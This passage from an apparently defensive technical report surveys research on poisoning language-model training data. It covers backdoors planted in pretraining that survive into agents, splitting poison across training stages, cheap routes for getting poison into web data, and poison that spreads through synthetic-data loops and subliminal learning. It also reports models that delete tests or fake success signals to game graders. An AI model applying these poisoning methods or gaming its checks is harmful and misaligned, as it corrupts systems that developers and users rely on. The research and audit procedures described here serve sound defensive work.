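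The same experiments show that some models and behaviours need much more poison than others, but they can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. No trigger had a detectable effect until poisoned examples made up about 0.35% of those the model had seen, over 2,000 times the share that 250 documents took up in the 13-billion-weight model. Most of the successful triggers worked at least 80% of the time once the share reached 0.7%, and all of them did by about 0.8%. However, the researchers increased the poison steadily during a single training run, so the number of poisoned examples rose along with the share, and the 0.35% threshold could equally be a threshold in the number of examples.

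Studies that vary model size and the amount of clean data separately are more informative. The fine-tuning results from Souly and colleagues are the clearest, because the model stayed the same while the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold. In pretraining, the evidence at a fixed model size covers only a fourfold range of data. In comparisons across model sizes, attacks on larger models may have succeeded partly because those models learn faster.

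Some evidence on false beliefs also favours the number. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained five models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their figures allow a rough comparison:

- The model with 65 million weights saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens, or 0.01% of its data, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points.
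- The model with 709 million weights saw about 284,000 poisoned tokens, or 0.001% of its data, and its preference rose by 11.1 points.

The effects are similar although the share differs tenfold. Here too, the second model was larger, so its size may account for part of the result.

In memorisation experiments by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, models memorised an inserted text better when it made up a larger share of the data. The two findings may be compatible, since a model has to get every token right to reproduce a passage but only has to start writing nonsense to reveal this backdoor. A little overwriting would then spoil the memorised passage but leave the backdoor intact.

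General damage does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on data with different poisoned shares and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

C × ε^a

where C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. Simple theory predicts that a equals 2. A small amount of poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and since training had brought the weights close to the lowest point of the error, the error rises with the square of that distance. In the experiments, a was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, which this smooth picture leaves out.

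Dilution helps a defender because the exponent a is positive. If a were 1.5, for example, ten times as much clean data would reduce the damage by a factor of about 32. An attacker would need 15 billion tokens to poison 0.1% of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's. That is about 36,000 times as many tokens as the 250 documents contained.

For simple backdoors, then, a developer should assume that more clean data offers little protection. The exact figure of 250 is less certain, because Llama 3 had over 50 times as much training text as the largest model in the experiment, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The experiment also measured the backdoor straight after pretraining, before the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that released chatbots go through.

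### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors they inserted during pretraining did not survive later training. In earlier work by Zhang and co-workers, backdoors that produced gibberish survived, but most of those that made a model obey harmful requests did not.

The strongest evidence that poisoning survives later training is from October 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the finished agent could run a command that gave the attacker control of the user's machine.

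The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that can occur in a user's request, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training. The table shows how often the finished agent ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

| Weights | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
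|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On similar requests without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability. All three models were trained on the same amount of poison in the same amount of text, so the rise from top to bottom is due to model size. It is unknown whether the rise continues in models hundreds of times larger.

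The poison in these runs amounted to about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts on the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%, so at this level chance matters more than the amount of poison. Each result comes from a single training run. The effect was weak but real, since the rate without the trigger was zero. The team did not test small amounts with the ordinary-text trigger, which was much stronger.

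Document counts are also an uneven measure because documents vary in length. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. Similar amounts of text produced a reliable effect when the behaviour was producing gibberish and no further training followed, but a barely detectable effect when the behaviour was a specific action that had to persist through the whole training process.

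False beliefs seem to fade more easily than backdoors. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, poisoning 0.1% of the data shifted every model's preferences by 18 to 21 percentage points after pretraining. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger models therefore lost more of the planted preference, but they kept more of the backdoor in the agent experiments.

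One possible explanation is that later training removes the behaviours its examples train against. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it directly counters a backdoor that makes the model obey them. It does little to remove an odd response to a trigger that never appears in the training data. This would fit the results from Zhang et al. and Hu et al., but nobody has tested it across all these behaviours in the same models.

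### Poison spread over several training stages

Different people often supply the data for different stages of training, but most studies poison only one stage. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who poisons two or more. The experiments tested a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests, using four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights.

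The first stage was fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. The second stage used preference data, pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Some models learned directly from the pairs, a method called DPO. For others, the team trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to grade answers in reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO.

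Clean preference data reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero with either method. The results with poison in both stages show that the backdoor had only become inactive, but a developer who tested the model after the clean training would probably conclude that it was gone. The figures below are for the smallest model, trained with DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Success rate of the backdoor |
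|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by splitting it between the stages. The table supports this only weakly. They add 0.5% and 1% to get a total budget of 1.5%, but the first is a percentage of 4,500 refusals and the second is a percentage of the preference pairs. Equal percentages may therefore not mean equal numbers of examples. The improvement from 92.8% to 100% is also small, and putting most of the poison in the first stage gave a worse result than putting all of it in the second.

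The PPO results are stronger evidence. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the refusals. Doing both made the backdoor work in the larger models, though the model with 1.7 billion weights resisted it.

This cooperation depends on both stages using the same trigger. When the team simulated two attackers working independently with different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the attack on the later stage dominated when both appeared together. The main danger is therefore one attacker with access to two stages. In the company's case, this could be a hired writer who also rates the chatbot's answers from several user accounts. A clean stage between two poisoned ones offers some protection, since clean DPO largely suppressed the first backdoor and poisoned PPO could not revive it.

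The company should test the model produced by the whole process, because a harmless result for one supplier's data does not prove that the data are safe in combination. A backdoor in Model 1 that survives all these stages might also reach Model 2 through synthetic data, so the company should test for that separately.

### How a stranger's text reaches the training data

The experiments so far assume that the poison is already in the dataset. In 2023, Carlini and co-workers showed that a stranger could put it there. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the content afresh. Whoever controls an address at the time of download controls what the developer gets, even if the page was harmless when the dataset's makers listed it. The researchers found that some of the addresses had expired and were for sale. They estimated that about $60 would have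 bought control of 0.01% of one dataset. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) identifies that dataset as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

Developers usually copy Wikipedia from periodic snapshots, and a false edit can end up in a snapshot even if editors soon remove it. Carlini and co-workers estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

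Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set, so Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web, and in particular at public comment sections. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and estimated the chance that a planted comment would get through each step of data collection. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments were still there after software had extracted the text from the page. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters that the makers of Dolma 3 use. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a randomly chosen page:

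0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 comments into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They ruled out online advertisements because the text Common Crawl stores does not include their content.

The team posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate leaves out spam protection that runs on a site's server. It also relies on one set of filters, and large companies' private filters may catch more or less. The simulated comments averaged 37 words, much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, so 250 comments might not be enough.

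Attackers may find it easier to influence models in languages with little text online, since the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the training text about a subject. Using a model to rewrite web text before training gives developers some accidental protection. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the unnatural strings used in some attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

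### Attempts outside the laboratory

At least one group has publicly tried to poison commercial models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that began in January 2026. Its members ask website owners to hide links to harmful training data in their pages, so that the software that collects text for AI companies will follow them. The data are mostly computer code with logic errors. On the project's website, the members call AI a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

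The technology news site The Register reported, based on one unnamed source, that the members work for major US AI companies. If this is true, the threat is more serious than the method suggests, because employees may know which filters their companies use and may have access to the data.

Poison Fountain is part of a broader protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make the leading chatbots useless and warns of a large risk of collateral damage. For instance, a less accurate chatbot would harm people who rely on it for medical or technical advice.

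General damage is the hardest of the three aims to achieve from the public web, because it depends on what share of the training data is harmful. A few thousand participating websites would supply a tiny part of a collection of trillions of tokens. Faulty code might do more harm than this suggests, since its effect depends mainly on its share of the code, but a developer can also run code and discard what fails. Backdoors need far less data, but neither article reports that the protesters have planted any.

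Neither article reports a measured effect on a released model. In the experiments above, the researchers poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves, so the experiments show that poisoning can work but not that it has happened in practice. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a successful backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger.

A false answer from a chatbot does not prove that anyone poisoned its training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a planted page can mislead them without changing their weights. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes an experiment in which five planted documents per question were enough to mislead such a system more than 90% of the time. To show that training was responsible, an investigator would have to turn off the search and then compare the model with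 one trained without the suspect text. Outsiders can sometimes turn off the search, but usually only the developer can make the comparison.

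## Checking whether implanted behaviour passes from one model to the next

A behaviour planted in Model 1 may pass to Model 2 when Model 1 writes training examples for Model 2. The planted text can reappear in the examples, where a reviewer could find it, but Model 2 may also acquire a trait from examples that show no sign of it. How often either happens depends on which questions Model 1 answers, how closely the two models are related and how the developer trains Model 2.

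### Why ordinary poison rarely reaches synthetic data

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how often planted content reappears in a model's output. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 80 or 100 (2%) were poisoned. Some models learned a false or slanted claim, such as a wrong value for the mathematical constant e. Others learned a backdoor, such as refusing to answer when a trigger appeared. Each model then answered ordinary questions that the attacker could not choose, drawn from public datasets. The infection rate is the share of the resulting synthetic examples that contain the planted content.

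Liang and colleagues tested five known kinds of backdoor with three behaviours each. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the trigger worked on the poisoned model more than 84% of the time, yet the infection rate never exceeded 0.45%. For planted claims, the infection rate reached at most 1.10%. They describe the infection rate as below 0.1%, but several values in their tables are higher.

Their explanation is that the questions rarely prompted the model to produce the planted content. They examined about 4.3 million questions and found that at most 0.24% of those in any dataset related to the planted subject. Planting more poison would not help the attacker much, because it does not change which questions the developer asks. The rarity of related questions cannot be the whole explanation, since 1.10% is more than four times 0.24%. Some of the planted text probably appeared in answers to questions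 about other subjects.

The company in the earlier example has less of this protection. Its users write the questions, so an attacker could use the trigger in chats and rate the answers highly. The company can restore some protection by itself choosing the prompts for synthetic data.

### Poison that appears in unrelated answers

Liang and colleagues then designed poison that tends to make a model trained on it produce the planted content even when answering unrelated questions. The attacker therefore no longer depends on the developer asking about the right subject.

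The table compares the two kinds of poison. For the planted claims, it shows the version of each kind with the highest infection rate. For the backdoors, it shows one common method, BadNet.

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary poison: success on the first model | Ordinary poison: infection rate | Designed poison: success on the first model | Designed poison: infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value of e | 84.2% | 1.10% | 94.7% | 62.4% |
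| Recommending one company | 5.3% | 0.06% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Backdoor: obeying harmful requests | 85.9% | 0.05% | 89.9% | 64.5% |
| Backdoor: negative answers | 99.5% | 0.15% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Backdoor: refusing to answer | 100% | 0.02% | 58.3% | 56.9% |

The designed poison often made the backdoor less reliable. The negative-answer and refusal backdoors worked less well on the first model in nine of ten cases across the five methods. Defenders can't rely on this weakness, because some variants combined a high infection rate with a success rate near 100%.

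The infection rate also overstates the danger in one respect, because it counts any answer that contains the planted text. In some published examples, the model repeated that e is 3.14 and then added that this is actually the value of π. A student model trained on that answer might learn the correction.

These figures cover only the step from the poisoned model to its synthetic data. For later models, Liang and colleagues provide only an appendix chart of five generations, each trained on the output of the one before. The effect of ordinary poison drops sharply after the first generation, while the effect of designed poison holds steady or grows. They give no figures with the chart and do not name the planted behaviour, so the chart is evidence of the direction of the change but not its size.

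### Following the poisoned share through a loop

A developer can estimate how much poison the next training set will contain from four numbers. Let s be the share of the next training set that is synthetic, r the infection rate, h the share that is outside data, and q the poisoned share of those outside data. Then

next poisoned share = s × r + h × q

Suppose that half of the training set is synthetic and the outside data contain no new poison. An infection rate of 0.2%, typical of the higher results for ordinary poison, gives

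0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 0% = 0.1%

At the designed poison's infection rate of 60%, 30% of the next model's data would be poisoned. The first model's data were 2% poisoned, so one round cuts the ordinary poison to a twentieth of its original share and multiplies the designed poison's share by 15.

The formula works only one generation ahead, because the next model will have its own infection rate. To go further, a developer has to assume how the infection rate depends on the poisoned share. The table uses an assumed rate of a tenth of the poisoned share for ordinary poison and a constant 60% for designed poison, with a million examples in each training set.

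| Training set for | Ordinary poison | Designed poison |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Model 2 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 300,000 |
| Model 4 | 2 or 3 | 300,000 |

Only the first-round infection rates are based on measurements. The later rows match the chart in the appendix, but a real loop could behave differently, for example if a grader rejects most of the infected answers.

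When ordinary poison enters with the outside data in every generation, most of the poison in each training set is new rather than inherited. If 0.1% of the outside data are poisoned each time, the poisoned data make up 0.05% of each training set, and copies inherited from earlier models raise the total only to about 0.053%. A developer who faces ordinary poison should therefore concentrate on incoming data. Designed poison, however, can affect all later generations after a single successful insertion.

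Using less synthetic data is not a practical defence against designed poison, because few self-improvement loops could work with little enough of it. An infection rate of 60% is 30 times the original 2%, so the poisoned share would grow in the next round if synthetic data made up more than a thirtieth of the training set.

### Whether a thousand copies are harmless

Even a poisoned share of 0.1% amounts to 1,000 examples in a training set of a million, four times the number that was enough for a backdoor in the 250-document experiment.

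The comparison is less alarming when measured in tokens. The planted claims in Liang and colleagues' experiments are single sentences of around ten words, so 1,000 of them come to perhaps 15,000 tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

The examples that one model produces for the next may also lack a backdoor's trigger. To pass on the backdoor, an example has to contain both the trigger and the response. Suppose that a rare code word makes Model 1 refuse to answer. The developer's questions never contain the code word, but Model 1 still refuses 1,000 of them. If Model 2 is trained on these refusals, it cannot learn from them to connect the code word with refusing. It may refuse slightly more often in general, which an ordinary test could reveal.

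A false claim has no trigger, so a model can learn it from any uncorrected copy. A developer who finds planted text in synthetic data should therefore count the examples that contain both the trigger and the behaviour separately from those that state a false claim without correcting it.

### Traits that pass without appearing in the data

Removing every copy of the planted text might not remove the risk. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that do not mention it. They called this subliminal learning. The main experiment had four steps.

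1. The researchers gave a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This copy, the student, never saw the instruction about owls.
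4. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. The comparison shows that the higher rate came from the teacher's trait rather than from training on numbers in general.

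Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that further training had made broadly misaligned, so that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its student became misaligned too, even though they had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the training data. The same happened when they trained a student on the teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, keeping only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. This second test is closer to practice, because developers often train new models on the reasoning of older ones.

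The researchers also tried to find the trait in the data. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify them, and gave a model examples in its prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait from them. None of these methods worked reliably.

### Why the two models have to be related

Subliminal learning depended on how the teacher and student were related. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its trait to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on another company's model, Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think both started from the same earlier version. The condition in the *Nature* paper is that the teacher and student have the same base model or "behaviourally matched" base models. This suggests that the data did not carry an ordinary message about owls, because an unrelated student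 should have been able to learn that too.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. A simplified case shows the idea. Let the student start from weights w, and let the teacher have weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J × d. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, its first step changes the student's weights by

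η × Jᵀ × J × d

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, we take its dot product with d:

η × |J × d|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, so the product could be negative.

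The theorem covers only one very small training step, while real training takes many larger ones, and it does not show that the trait becomes strong enough to notice. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A teacher that is only instructed to love owls has the same weights as the student, so the theorem explains that experiment only by analogy.

Both the 2025 report and the *Nature* paper demonstrate the effect in a small neural network. A student network learned from a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, even though it saw no images of digits and was not trained on the outputs that name the digits. The result suggests that the effect does not require a language model.

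The company in the earlier example pretrains Model 2 from scratch, which should make subliminal learning from Model 1 less likely. A developer who fine-tunes several versions from one base model faces a higher risk of it, because all the versions share their starting weights.

Evidence of transfer between unrelated models is limited. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Draganov and co-workers in which a trait passed between different base models through written answers. Some of those answers still contained ideas associated with the trait after filtering, so the second model could have learned the trait from their content in the ordinary way.

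### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher, instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. Another model judged how faithfully each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or that contained words linked to the animal. A second judge later rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases it checked.

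The team fine-tuned each student on 10,000 paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about animals, 200 times each. The control was a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction.

| Animal | Increase over the control student, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

In a further test, the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted its favourite animal. The student's preference still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. When the teacher with no favourite paraphrased the same insults, there was no significant effect, so frequent mentions of the animal do not explain the result.

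Subliminal learning can therefore occur even when the content is faithful, at least in this model. The size of the effect is less certain. Gisler and colleagues calculated statistical significance from differences among the 50 questions, which does not show how much the result would change if the teacher wrote a new set of paraphrases. They also tested only animal preferences and did not have people check the paraphrases systematically.

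### The case that the effect depends on the training method

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, challenged the idea that subliminal learning is a general danger. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original table of weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r sets the number of weights in B and A, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million of its weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain only 64,000.

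Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment at many ranks, usually with six separately generated datasets for each setting. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that named the animal. In every column except the last, the model had its default system prompt, a short standing instruction identifying it as Qwen.

| Animal | Before training | At the best rank | At rank 512 | At the best rank, tested without the system prompt |
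|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 (rank 8) | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 21.4 (rank 64) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 50.4 (rank 32) | 10.3 | 12.9 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 71.9 (rank 128) | 6.5 | 7.9 |

The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Applying the LoRA correction only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt reproduced most of the effect. This suggests that the student had learned to associate the trait with words that were present throughout its training.

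Matching the prompts in training and testing does not fully explain the results, however. When the team moved the text of the system prompt into the user's message for the test, the preference for owls reached 57.9%, far above the best result with matching prompts. For cats, using the same prompt naming ChatGPT in training and testing produced no effect at any rank. Results also differed between models, with Gemma 3 showing the effect and Llama 3.1 showing almost none.

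These results explain why experiments with open models had been inconsistent, but they do not explain the strong and regular effects in the GPT-4.1 models. Both Cloud et al. and Gisler et al. fine-tuned those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. The two sets of findings may agree if the service uses LoRA, but the claim in the paper's title is too broad if it uses full fine-tuning.

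Other evidence fits poorly with that title. The theorem does not require low-rank training, and the small digit-recognition network is not a fine-tuned language model. Nief and colleagues studied simple preferences, so they did not test whether the transfer of misalignment depends on rank. They list a single learning rate, although full fine-tuning often needs a lower one than LoRA, and a different rate might change the result.

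Even if subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, it can still matter to developers because LoRA is common. For now, they should treat it as a real but unreliable effect. Where they have a choice, they can use a teacher with a different base model from the student's, fine-tune all the weights, or vary the prompts during training. Varying the prompts follows from the findings on prompts, but Nief and colleagues did not test it as a defence.

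### Bias that grows without an attacker

A loop can also strengthen a trait that nobody planted. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with 500 million weights on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on them, and repeated this for five rounds. In each round, the team discarded the synthetic biographies from the round before.

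To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose the right profession for real biographies of men and women. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right for each sex. They averaged the squared differences into one score, so a higher score means more unequal treatment. They also gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

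The model either continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens or wrote a new one after seeing three real examples.

| Round | Bias score, continuing real text | MMLU, continuing real text | Bias score, writing from examples | MMLU, writing from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.18 | 42.1 | 13.18 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 42.0 | 16.36 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.5 | 18.82 | 38.8 |
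| 3 | 15.90 | 35.5 | 15.64 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.8 | 13.93 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.1 | 13.45 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model shows strong signs of collapse. The first-round results support this, since the bias score rose by about a fifth or more while general knowledge hardly changed. By the third round, general knowledge had also fallen considerably. The researchers also note that the model kept getting better at predicting text, but they measured this on each round's own training data, so the improvement may mean only that the synthetic biographies became more predictable.

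When the model wrote from examples, the bias score fell back almost to its starting point. By then, the model's accuracy at choosing professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the lower bias score may partly reflect more mistakes about everyone. An auditor who looked only at the bias score might think the model had improved.

The team also restarted from an earlier model in each round, so that changes to the weights could not build up. General knowledge then fell much less, but the bias scores still ended at 17.92 and 18.90, so the synthetic data themselves seem to carry the bias. These results come from one small model and one type of text, and larger models may behave differently.

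In the first method, the model's existing associations became stronger. For example, it became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. Pope and colleagues predicted similar feedback for a model that filters text instead of writing it.

### Comparing the successors of clean and altered teachers

A developer can measure how easily traits pass through a particular loop by planting harmless ones in one model and looking for them in the next. The canary audit described earlier does this for private records. A test for behaviour needs two teachers that differ only in the planted traits, because a student can also change for other reasons, such as the growth of an existing bias.

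The company could plant three traits that cover the different routes:

- a backdoor that makes the model end its answer with the name of a colour when an invented word appears;
- a false claim about an imaginary town;
- a preference for one kind of tree.

It should keep these models away from its products and delete them after the test. The procedure has six steps.

1. Make both teachers from the same base model. Fine-tune one on clean data, and the other on the same data with the planted examples added.
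2. Check that the traits work in the altered teacher. If they do not, the rest of the test has no meaning.
3. Give both teachers the same prompts, drawn from those the company really uses, and apply the usual filters to their answers. Record the infection rate before and after filtering. Repeat this with at least six random seeds to get six pairs of datasets.
4. Train a student on each dataset with the method, rank and system prompt that the company uses in production. Train a few more students from an unrelated base model.
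5. Test every student for each trait, with and without the trigger, and with system prompts that differ from the one in training. Include the base model as a reference. Also measure existing biases and general ability.
6. Let the students write the next datasets, and repeat the test for at least two more generations.

The repeated datasets in step 3 matter because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating data explained most of the variation in subliminal learning, far more than the seed for training. The invented results below illustrate this for the planted tree preference, giving the percentage of answers that name the tree.

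| Pair of datasets | Student of the clean teacher | Student of the altered teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 31 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 28 | 16 |

The average difference is 9 percentage points. Treating each pair as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 17 points. The trait therefore probably passes on, but the company knows little about how strongly. If it had trained only one pair, it might have found no effect or an effect of 18 points. Asking each student 10,000 questions would not solve this problem, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the datasets.

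The pattern across the students can suggest how a trait travelled.

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text appears in the synthetic data, and students show the trait | The teacher copies it into its answers | Remove the affected examples and change the prompts |
| No planted text appears, and only students with the same base model show the trait | Subliminal learning | Use a teacher with a different base model, or repeat the test with full fine-tuning |
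| Students show the trait only under the system prompt from training | The trait depends on the prompt | Test future models under the prompts that users will meet |
| Students of both teachers become more biased | The loop strengthens an existing bias | Add human data that correct it, and measure it in every generation |
| No student shows any planted trait | The traits do not pass on, or the test is too weak | Train one student directly on the planted examples to check that the test can detect them |

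A trait that is weak in the first students may still grow, so the company should compare its strength across generations. If the difference between the two lines of models shrinks each time, the loop is losing the trait. If the difference holds steady or grows, the company should fix the cause before it trains Model 2.

The test measures how well the loop transmits known traits, but it cannot reveal an unknown trait in the real Model 1. If the company suspects that someone altered Model 1, it can train one set of students on Model 1's data and another on data from a trusted older model. A difference between the two sets of students would justify an investigation but would not prove tampering, because the teachers also differ in many harmless ways.

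## Protecting tasks, graders, user feedback and stored memories

An attacker can corrupt a self-improvement loop without writing any false documents. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely whether or not the scores are correct, so whoever controls the tasks or scores also controls what the model learns. An attacker who can change an agent's stored memories has similar control, because the agent reads them before it acts. Chen and colleagues treat every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. If the signal is wrong, the loop trains the model on the error, whether an attacker, a careless engineer or the model itself caused it.

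### One coding task from creation to weight update

Suppose the company in the earlier example picks an open-source booking program, and Model 1 removes the function that checks whether two bookings overlap. As before, Model 1 describes the missing function and tries to rewrite it, this time making ten attempts. The program's original tests score each attempt.

Many developers build such tasks from bug reports instead. In the usual method, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), they take a bug and its fix from a public program's history, reset the program to an earlier state, and give the model the bug report. They then score the model with hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Either method can go wrong at six points.

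| Step | What can go wrong | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses a program | An attacker has changed the program or its tests, for example from a maintainer's stolen account | To write the code the attacker wants |
| Someone, or a model, writes the description | It leaves out a requirement that the tests check | To guess hidden details |
| The company sets up a copy of the program | The copy still contains the answer, for example in its later history | To look for answers instead of working them out |
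| The model makes its attempts | The model changes or deletes the tests, or exits early with a success signal | To fake a pass |
| The tests score the attempts | The tests are too strict or too lenient | To avoid good solutions, or to stop halfway |
| The training procedure updates the weights | An insider has altered the stored scores | Whatever the altered scores favour |

Only the faults in the first and last rows require an attacker. The others can arise in ordinary engineering, and Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) ran into some of these in *Avalon-M1*, when they trained a model with 120 billion weights in 147 environments, each of which combines tasks with the files, tools and grader they need. The reward hacks they list (ways to score without doing the task) include leaked reference answers and solutions that a model could recover from the environment.

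### Faulty graders

The most detailed figures on faulty graders come from two OpenAI audits, one of SWE-bench Verified and one of SWE-Bench Pro. Developers use both datasets to evaluate coding models, not to train them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered only one of the three bugs that its tests checked.

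The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Such problems are more likely to be faulty than the rest. The 82 or so faulty problems make up about 16% of all 500. This is a minimum, since the other 362 may contain faults too.

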